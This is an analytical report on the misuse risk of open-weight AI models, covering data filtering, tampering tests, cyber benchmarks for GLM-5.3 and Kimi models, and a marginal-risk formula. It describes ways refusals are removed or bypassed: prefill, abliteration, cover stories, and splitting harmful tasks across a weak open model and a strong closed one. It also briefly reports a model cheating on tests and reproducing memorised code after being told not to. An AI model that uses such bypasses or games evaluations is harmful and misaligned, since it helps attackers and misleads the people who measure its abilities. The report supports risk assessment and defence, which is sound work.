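A defence that resists thousands of training steps may still not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that training for that long might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. But the attacker also needs suitable text to train on, and nobody has established how hard that is to get. Finding this text could be the main obstacle for someone without expert knowledge, who might not know which documents to collect or which ones are wrong.

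Attackers can also give the model the missing information instead of fine-tuning it. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Filtering therefore protects less if the model can search the web. Some unlearning methods helped against this attack, but tampering removed their protection.

A model that knows the subject may still be better at deciding what to search for and which results to trust. Human experts search more effectively than beginners, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test with large models. An evaluator could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and compare how well they do on a long task.

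Filtering hasn't always worked. Casper and colleagues cite one ineffective attempt on gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering can build a fairly durable safeguard when it removes whole scientific or engineering subjects, but not when it removes niche topics or targets a model's behaviour, such as how toxic it is or whether it refuses. The limits of filtering for behaviour may explain why SafeLM did badly in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, if its training shaped how it responds to harmful requests more than what it knows.

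It is also unclear whether a model could work out dangerous information from harmless text. Language models can sometimes combine scattered facts into a conclusion that no single document contains. A filter that checks documents one at a time could miss such facts.

Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, so that a jailbroken model gives a wrong answer. Casper and colleagues report that this false information doesn't reliably carry over to new questions.

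An ordinary jailbreak test can give a badly misleading result for a filtered model. If the judge can't spot wrong answers, the attack success rate could reach 100% even when the model has no knowledge of the subject. To test whether a model lacks knowledge, researchers have to check whether its answers are correct.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for good results. It kept general coding skills. AsiaOne reports that the aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

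Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which models find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Similar version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

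The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3 at hacking, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point gain without the cuts. So most of the improvement didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed.

General coding skill probably explains much of this, since someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it. Casper and colleagues had already questioned whether filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive security work. A biology filter can remove a subject that most users never need, but a model would be a poor coding assistant if a filter removed everything useful for hacking.

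K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, with much more training. If Moonshot started from K3's weights, the new model would have kept any hacking knowledge already in K3. That would make K3.1 Pro a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, which trained its models from scratch.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already available as an open-weight model and scored higher than K3.1 Pro, so on this test K3.1 Pro added no capability that attackers couldn't already get. The unfiltered version would have scored about 5 points above V4.1-Flash. Filtering may have kept Moonshot from setting a new hacking record for open-weight models, even though the filtered model was still very capable.

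### Why a jailbreak rate of 99.4% doesn't contradict this

In November, FAR.AI tested whether Kimi K3.1 Pro would refuse harmful requests. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers used the same short prefill for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%.

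To misuse a model, someone needs it to be capable of the task, which Moonshot's test measures, and to comply with the request, which FAR.AI's test measures. As a rough illustration, suppose both sets of figures applied to the same hacking tasks, and that prefill didn't make the model less capable.

| Situation | Willing | Able | Useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, direct request | 0.3% | 81% | 0.2% |
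| Released model, prefill | 99.4% | 81% | 81% |
| Version without the cuts, prefill | 99.4% | 90.5% | 90% |

Refusal training is very effective against someone who only asks directly, but it does almost nothing once they can prefill the start of the model's reply. The cuts to the training data have a small effect, which remains after an attacker gets past the refusals. To reverse the cuts, the attacker would have to teach the model the missing skills.

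The two tests used different tasks. FAR.AI's requests also covered chemical and biological attacks, while the cuts Moonshot announced concerned hacking. We therefore can't use a high compliance rate on biology requests to judge whether the cuts worked.

A model may not refuse hacking tasks in the first place. When the British and American government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3, they found that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. K3 was limited more by its ability than by its refusals. In a separate test of that ability, a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, according to NIST, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

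The 99.4% result applies to people who host the model themselves, however FAR.AI ran its test, because they can prefill answers. We can't tell from the figure alone whether FAR.AI used Moonshot's API or ran downloaded weights. We can't infer it from the date either, because Moonshot had planned to publish the weights by November 4, five days before FAR.AI published its results.

How FAR.AI accessed the model makes a big difference to Moonshot's customers. If FAR.AI ran the weights itself, the test measured only the refusal training, and customers might also face a filter like the one Agarwal found on Moonshot's service for Kimi K3. If FAR.AI used Moonshot's API, as Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's in May, the attack also got past any filter the service ran, and other customers with access to prefill could probably repeat it.

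### How often do developers test for tampering?

Developers of leading open-weight models rarely report such tests. In a survey published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one case, in which OpenAI reported fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm before release to see what an attacker could achieve. The technical reports for most other leading models don't mention any tampering tests.

Moonshot's comparison shows how much hacking ability K3.1 Pro lost because of the cuts, but not how easily someone could restore it. A tester could measure this by fine-tuning the released model on hacking material and recording how its score changes with more training. The cuts would offer little protection against a skilled attacker if the score reached 90% after an hour on rented hardware, but much more if that took weeks and a large collection of specialised data.

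Developers have no standard procedure for tampering tests. Some researchers measure an attack in training steps, while others count tokens, computing power or effort, which makes results hard to compare. The outcome can also depend heavily on the settings and training data the attacker chooses. Casper and colleagues point to two recent software toolkits for these tests, but neither covers the full range of methods.

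Most research on tamper resistance has focused on fine-tuning. People can also weaken safeguards by deleting some of a model's weights, merging the model with another, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Some of these changes are routine, so a user might weaken a safeguard by accident. Researchers have not tested tamper-resistant defences against attackers who deliberately use these methods.

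Leaving tampering out of a test also rewards the wrong defences. Suppose one developer spends heavily on filtering its training data, while another adds a little refusal training that anyone can remove in an hour. If the test uses only direct requests, the second developer's model could easily look safer.

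## How much does an open model without refusals add to what attackers could already do?

An open model without refusals doesn't increase the danger if the people who would misuse it can already get equally good help elsewhere, such as from an older open-weight model, a jailbroken closed model, a search engine or a textbook. To estimate its marginal risk, we have to work out how much more they could do with it than with these other sources.

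### Calculating marginal risk

For a group of people who want to cause the same kind of harm,

marginal risk = N × (p_model − p_alternative) × H

Here N is the number of people, p_model is the chance that one of them succeeds with the model, p_alternative is the chance with the best tool they could otherwise use, and H is the harm from one success.

Suppose 100 people are trying to break into company networks. With existing tools, each has a 2% chance of succeeding, so we would expect two break-ins. With a new open-weight model, each has a 3% chance, so we would expect three. The model adds one break-in, not three, because two would have happened without it.

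A jailbreak can't add more break-ins than a model without refusals would. Suppose half of the 100 people can't get past the model's refusals and go back to their old tools, which give each of them a 2% chance of breaking in instead of 3%. The expected number of break-ins is then 50 × 2% + 50 × 3% = 2.5. A new jailbreak that worked for everybody would raise it to 3, adding half a break-in.

Different groups need separate calculations. In this invented example, the harm from a novice's success counts as 1 unit.

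| Group | People | Chance with existing tools | Chance with the model | Added successes | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experts | 10 | 20% | 21% | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

The model doubles the novices' chances of success and barely improves the experts', but the experts cause most of the added harm because each of their successes does more damage. If an expert's success did only as much damage as a novice's, the novices would cause ten times as much of the added harm as the experts. People who agree about what a model can do may therefore still disagree about its marginal risk, because they have different attackers in mind.

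A release can also attract people who would otherwise not have tried. Suppose 50 newcomers join the original 100 because the model makes the work easier. Their chance of breaking in without it was zero, so if each now has a 3% chance, they add another 1.5 break-ins on average.

The hardest part to estimate is often what attackers could use instead of the open model. A closed model is a realistic alternative only to the extent that attackers can get it to help them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's official API was one in May 2026, when a public jailbreak worked on it. Claude Mythos 5.2, however capable, is not one for someone Anthropic hasn't verified.

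### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker can modify.

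"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do substantial further training on it.

The researchers first removed the model's refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. They could then measure what the model was able to do without refusals affecting the results.

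For biology, they trained the model to browse the web while it reasoned. The training data included public question sets, OpenAI's internal data on practical laboratory knowledge, and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden string. The table compares the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

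| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge for biological threats | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
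| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

On the test that required long written answers, the released model scored about 0% because it refused, which is why the researchers had to remove refusals first. Human experts scored around 20%, and the fine-tuned model beat them. However, the fine-tuned model remained worse than experts at debugging protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

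The cyber training hardly helped. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many tries when searching a program for flaws in private, but would probably attract attention doing so on a live network.

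Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but that its marginal risk was small. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### How far can we trust that conclusion?

OpenAI was judging its own product, but one of the main weaknesses in its comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival open-weight models than it is. OpenAI did not give the rivals the same harmful training or tools. If it had, their worst-case scores would probably have been higher and gpt-oss's lead smaller.

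The tests may also have underestimated gpt-oss because they used fairly small training sets and simple agent tools. An attacker with better data and tools could get better results from it. The same attacker could also use that data and those tools on a rival model, so part of the error cancels out when we calculate the difference between the two models.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. If o3's safeguards prevented this, the attacker's real alternative was weaker, and gpt-oss added more than this comparison suggests. The comparison with other open-weight models doesn't have this problem, because attackers could already download them.

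None of the scores is a probability of causing harm. We can't infer from a lead of 3 to 5 points on biology questions whether an attacker's chance of success goes from 2% to 3% or doesn't change.

Bengio and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues both warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up. Suppose every new model adds one percentage point to the chance of a break-in in the example above. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only one expected break-in compared with the last one, but after five releases the expected number has risen from two to seven.

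All the baselines in the study are now out of date. In 2025, every model the researchers had evaluated was well below OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber, the level at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Open-weight models have since become much better at cyber tasks. The method is still good for testing a new release, but it needs newer models for comparison.

### How far behind are open-weight models on cyber tasks?

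In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and closed ones at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute measured the gap by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and comparing the release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Similar closed model | Gap |
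|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The network test, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind. When a model stalls partway through, we also can't tell whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or had trouble keeping a long plan going.

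CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. It compared the model's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier, in December 2025. So even for one open model, the gap with closed models depends on the skill being measured.

Open-weight models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds and nobody notices the failures, but they help little if it always stalls at the same step.

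Defenders can use a gap in months to estimate how long they have before an ability becomes available without safeguards. But the gap is a poor measure of marginal risk, because abilities can improve a lot in a few months. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps since its testing began, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match them.

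### Kimi K3 fell short on complete exploits

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did not match the most capable models. In a preliminary joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran it on all 41 flaws in ExploitBench, the exploit-building test that CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but these scores include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code they like. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

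On this test, Kimi K3 therefore added nothing to GLM-5.2 for an attacker who needs the model to write the whole exploit. It could still help a skilled attacker, who might be able to finish a partial exploit.

Kimi K3 did better on the simulated company network, where it averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

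The assessment used versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare ability, but it doesn't reflect the options attackers have, because most of them can't use those versions, while anyone with suitable hardware can run Kimi K3.

### GLM-5.3 and the last stage

The situation changed in August 2026, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), it has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. Its improvement over GLM-5.2 therefore presumably comes from later training or changes to the way it works.

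In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. Vonk (2026), who usually argues for running models locally, reports the results in the blog post *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On 100 tasks from other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero.

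CAISI published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic's. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind the best American models. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best American model. On ExploitGym, another test of building exploits, it scored 9.4%, compared with 44.4%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, about four months before GLM-5.3, so if GLM-5.3 roughly matches it, GLM-5.3 should be about four months behind. The ExploitBench percentages differ mainly because Anthropic counted only complete exploits and weighted every attempt equally, while CAISI gave credit for partial progress and took the best of three attempts.

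Japan's AI Safety Institute has also tested GLM-5.3, and its results show how much the two kinds of score can differ. According to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the institute tried each ExploitBench flaw once and recorded both the marks and the number of flaws for which each model reached the top stage.

| Model | Average marks | Flaws taken to the top stage |
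|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 52.1% | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6% | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.0% | 0 of 41 |

GLM-5.3 earned more than half of the marks but reached the top stage for eight of the 41 flaws. That stage is defined slightly more broadly here than in the Kimi K3 assessment, and in seven of the eight cases GLM-5.3 could run arbitrary code. Running all 41 tasks would have cost about $679 at the developer's prices, or roughly $17 per flaw.

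In the institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 earned only 3.8% of the marks, far below GLM-5.2, because on 32 of the 41 tasks it never submitted anything to the scoring tool. The institute then changed three settings that controlled how the test program handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 52.1%. A government relying on the first run would have concluded that the new model was nearly harmless. Claude Opus 4.8's score comes from the institute's earlier evaluation, not the rerun, so the comparison with it is less certain.

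### Longer attacks

Building an exploit is only part of breaking into a network. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

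The best closed models are well ahead on this kind of work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, although the two sets of tests were not identical.

Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If that is the right comparison, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind on long attacks, twice the lag CAISI estimated for cyber ability overall. UK AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which was further behind on the simulated network than on short tasks. Open-weight models may be catching up faster on individual skills than on combining them, though the evidence for long attacks comes from few tests.

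### What did GLM-5.3 add for attackers?

Most attackers could not use Mythos Preview, so it is the wrong baseline for them. Before August 2026, their best options were probably open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, or whatever help they could get from a publicly available closed model. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 produced a complete exploit on ExploitBench in these government tests. If the Japanese results are right, Claude Opus 4.8 would have been a weaker tool for this job even without safeguards.

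GLM-5.3 was a large step up from those options, which supports Fasano and colleagues' assessment that it significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Vonk points out that the report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. But CAISI, the Japanese institute and Irregular also found strong cyber abilities, so the finding about capability doesn't depend on Anthropic.

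The finding about safeguards depends more on Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each in a simulated world, with results ranging from 64% to 100%.

| Method | What the attacker must control | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude through its API |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cover story | Their own messages | 64% | Refused |
| Prefill | The start of the model's reasoning | 92% | The API doesn't allow it |
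| Abliteration | The weights | 100% | The weights aren't available |

Claude was tested only with the cover story, so the other two rows compare what customers can get from each model rather than how well the models resist the same attack. That difference still matters to someone choosing which model to misuse.

Anthropic spent about $4,400 in computing time on abliteration, and estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Afterwards, the model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Most attackers wouldn't have to pay for this, because altered copies were online within days of the model's release. They would still have to pay for hardware, since the model needs data-centre equipment.

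Removing the refusals probably accounts for little of the danger from cyberattacks. Irregular met no refusals, and the official model built exploits for the Japanese institute. Like its predecessor, GLM-5.3 seems to refuse mainly when the user states a harmful purpose, so an attacker who doesn't state one might never need an altered copy. Most of the marginal risk here came from publishing a capable model, and a new jailbreak for GLM-5.3 would add little.

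The size of that risk also depends on how soon another developer would have released something similar. If a model adds two successful attacks a month, and an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared four months later anyway, the release adds eight attacks. The relevant gap is between this open-weight model and the next, not between open-weight and closed models. Moonshot and DeepSeek have since released open-weight models that do well on Moonshot's own hacking test, so GLM-5.3 is now part of the baseline for judging new releases.

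### From a test network to a real one

All these scores come from conditions that make an attack easier than usual. ExploitBench runs Chrome's JavaScript engine alone. In a real browser, an attacker who takes over the engine still has to escape a sandbox that blocks access to the rest of the computer. Companies may also have installed the fix for a known flaw before anyone attacks them.

The model might also have seen the answers in training, since information about known flaws is public. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Japanese institute couldn't tell whether GLM-5.3 worked out its exploits or had already learned them. Irregular found direct evidence of memorisation in a different test, where the model had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, memorised code had contributed to the answer. In another test, the model kept reproducing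 memorised code after being told not to. Memorisation matters less when judging attacks on known flaws, because a real attacker would benefit from it too, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how well a model would find new flaws.

Anthropic's experiments with its own researchers partly address both objections. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for an estimated $20.40. These are single successes by experts, so we can't calculate a success rate, but they show that the ability isn't limited to the benchmark.

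UK AISI's simulated company network has no defenders, and the model pays no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a route to the end existed. This matters for marginal risk because defenders could change the gap between models. On that network, the best closed model has a success rate of 70% and Kimi K3 has one of 10%. If defenders on a real network stopped nine of every ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, whichever model the attacker used, the rates would fall to 7% and 1%, and the gap would shrink from 60 percentage points to 6. If defenders mostly caught the weaker model, the stronger one would keep more of its advantage. We can't tell from this test which case is closer to the truth.

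A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe either. UK AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers can change the tools, instructions and number of attempts, and the Japanese institute's first run shows how much such settings can matter.

The formula for marginal risk also leaves out defenders' use of the model. Fasano and colleagues accept that people securing their own systems can benefit from GLM-5.3. If defenders use it to find and fix flaws, p_model falls for every attacker, including those who use other tools. The balance could change over time, since an attacker can use a new exploit immediately, while a company may take weeks to install a fix.

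### Combining an open model with a closed one

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), a version of the covert-adversaries benchmark mentioned earlier, examines an attacker who uses two models instead of one. A strong closed model has the knowledge needed for a harmful task but refuses to help. The attacker therefore uses a small open-weight model without refusals, which lacks that knowledge, to split the task into questions that look harmless. The strong model answers them, and the small model combines the answers.

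Brown and colleagues measure the benefit as

uplift = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of harmful tasks completed correctly with the attack and r_weak is the share the weak model completes by itself. This is the difference in the marginal-risk formula, measured on test questions instead of real attempts.

Existing tests were too easy to measure how much an open model without refusals adds to what attackers could already do. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and open-weight models without refusals were enough for most of the tasks. With a simple jailbreak, most of the weak models they tried scored over 80% on the parts of HarmBench about cybercrime and chemical and biological harm.

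They therefore generated 4,800 biology questions and kept only those that strong models answered the same way, safety-trained models refused to answer, and weak models got wrong. This left 50 multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share answered correctly for three of the closed models they tested. Each attack made at most twelve calls to the closed model per question.

| Closed model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Best splitting attack |
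|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting helped most with GPT-5, the model that best resisted ordinary jailbreaks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best jailbreak worked as well as splitting or slightly better. Better refusals may therefore push attackers towards splitting without stopping them.

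The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift, because GPT-5 scored 1.3% by refusing and an attacker could always guess instead. Brown and colleagues report that the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well as random guessing, which would score 25% if each question has four options. The uplift would then be about 26 percentage points.

Even that figure applies only to someone whose hardware limits them to a small model. Brown and colleagues treated an answer as correct if GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, all gave it. So both open-weight models had answered every question in the final set correctly, and an attacker who could run DeepSeek-V3 would not have needed GPT-5 for these questions. To measure what a closed model adds for people with better hardware, researchers would need questions that the best open-weight models can't answer.

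A weak open-weight model without refusals can add to the danger by making a stronger model usable. With Qwen2.5-7B, someone who already had access to GPT-5 got about half of the questions right, compared with less than a fifth from the best ordinary jailbreak. Comparing the two models' abilities would miss this contribution. A person who knew the subject could perhaps split the task without the smaller model's help.

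When an attacker uses a closed model alongside an open-weight one, the closed model's provider has a chance to intervene, which no provider has if the attacker only uses self-hosted models. A filter that reads one message at a time will usually miss the attack, so Brown and colleagues recommend looking for a harmful pattern across all of a customer's questions in different conversations. But an attacker could spread the questions over several accounts or providers, and no provider can see what the attacker does with the open-weight model.

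### Biology needs its own evidence

We can't infer from the cyber results that open-weight models have become equally useful for making biological weapons. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests. One ability can also improve without the other. In the gpt-oss study, similar training methods produced substantial gains on several biology tests but almost none on cyber tasks, partly because refusals and web access mattered for biology but not for cyber.

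The 2026 evidence is mainly about whether models answer. CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers in its biology test were correct, and Zhu and colleagues tested only closed models. Neither study shows how much further someone would get with an open-weight model than with the best alternative.

Success is also harder to test in biology. A computer can run an exploit and check within seconds whether it works. Someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials, carry out laboratory work and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. The contrast in OpenAI's study between written answers and debugging protocols suggests that a good score on written questions may be weak evidence that a model can help with the practical work.

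A more direct test would have beginners attempt a safe laboratory task, half using an open-weight model without refusals and half using the best tools they could otherwise get. The difference between the two groups' success rates would estimate p_model − p_alternative for that task.

Such trials can detect only fairly large effects. Suppose the true success rates were 2% and 3%, as in the example of the 100 people. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 in each, they would expect one success in one group and one or two in the other.

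## What has happened since capable open models were released?

Tests show that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits and that its refusals are easy to remove. There is much less public evidence of what people have done with open models. It includes clear criminal use of image generators and some partly documented cases involving language models. The best-documented cyberattacks involve closed models.

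### Documented misuse

The clearest case is the production of sexual abuse images of children. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that open models are the "tool of choice" for people who make these images, because the models run offline on the user's own device, where others have little chance to moderate them. These offenders benefit from having no provider, whether or not anyone has altered the weights.

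It is often unclear which language model an attacker used. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. "Open-source" could describe only the agent program, which might run on either a closed or an open-weight model. If we don't know the model, we also can't tell whether anyone had removed its refusals.

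ThreatCluster's *Open-Weight AI Model GLM-5.2 Sparks Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that people on Russian-language forums began sharing jailbreaks for GLM-5.2 in June, within days of its release. In this case the posters named the model, and its refusals were presumably still in place, since people needed jailbreaks to get around them. The posts show that people wanted to misuse GLM-5.2, but not that they managed to attack anyone with it.

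Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremists' use of technology, has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with a real plot or attack. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about the organisation's safety benchmark, the cases involve at least 11 AI tools and have links to more than 70 deaths. The total doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones, and we can't tell from it how many of the deaths would have happened without AI.

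None of these language-model cases shows that removing refusals changed the outcome, and an attacker may not need to remove them. Tech Against Terrorism sent harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, without jailbreaks. The models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was explicitly harmful and 42% when it was research. Two altered models in the sample complied with 89% and 100%. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office also got viable plans for terrorist attacks from four closed models, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

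Misuse of closed models is documented in more detail, because their developers can examine what customers did. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two Anthropic reports on semi-autonomous hacking, one about an espionage campaign. Outsiders can't edit Claude's weights to remove its refusals, so these attackers must have got its help some other way.

### Lambert's argument

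Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* on October 6, 2026 that the predicted disaster had not arrived. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) repeats the main passage and names some of the warnings of disaster. In April, for example, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Claude Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the fallout could be severe if abilities like Mythos's spread.

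Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that prompted those warnings, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed in the month or more since its weights became public. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, and that the increase in attacks would have looked like a faster version of the existing trend.

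Blanco (2026) reports that in *GLM-5.3*, Lambert admits to having a lot to learn about cybersecurity and expects the true answer to take years. Lambert also points out that, according to public information, closed models rather than open ones caused most existing attacks.

One weakness of the argument is that defenders had time to prepare between April and September. Those with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that period, according to Fasano and colleagues. If they fixed many of these before GLM-5.3 came out, attackers using GLM-5.3 had fewer easy targets than they would have had with an open Mythos in April. A quiet September is therefore better evidence about releasing such a model after a delay than about releasing it immediately.

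October was less quiet, and people began to speak of "Black October" after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell and one involving GitLab. Then the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions. Lambert cautions that the crypto industry had many hacks before AI. A disclosure is also different from an attack, since a defender may have found the flaw first.

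On October 30, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and now doubted that "fine" was the right word for a change that would force the software industry to do a lot of expensive work. Lambert also cited an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. To cause harm, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

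### What can silence show?

Suppose attackers carried out k serious attacks with an open-weight model, and each had a probability d of becoming public with the model correctly identified. If these discoveries are independent, the chance of hearing about none of them is

(1 − d)^k.

The table compares two detection rates. It assumes that we start out thinking it equally likely that there were five attacks or none.

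| Chance of detecting and attributing each attack | Chance of silence if there were five attacks | Chance that there were five attacks, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
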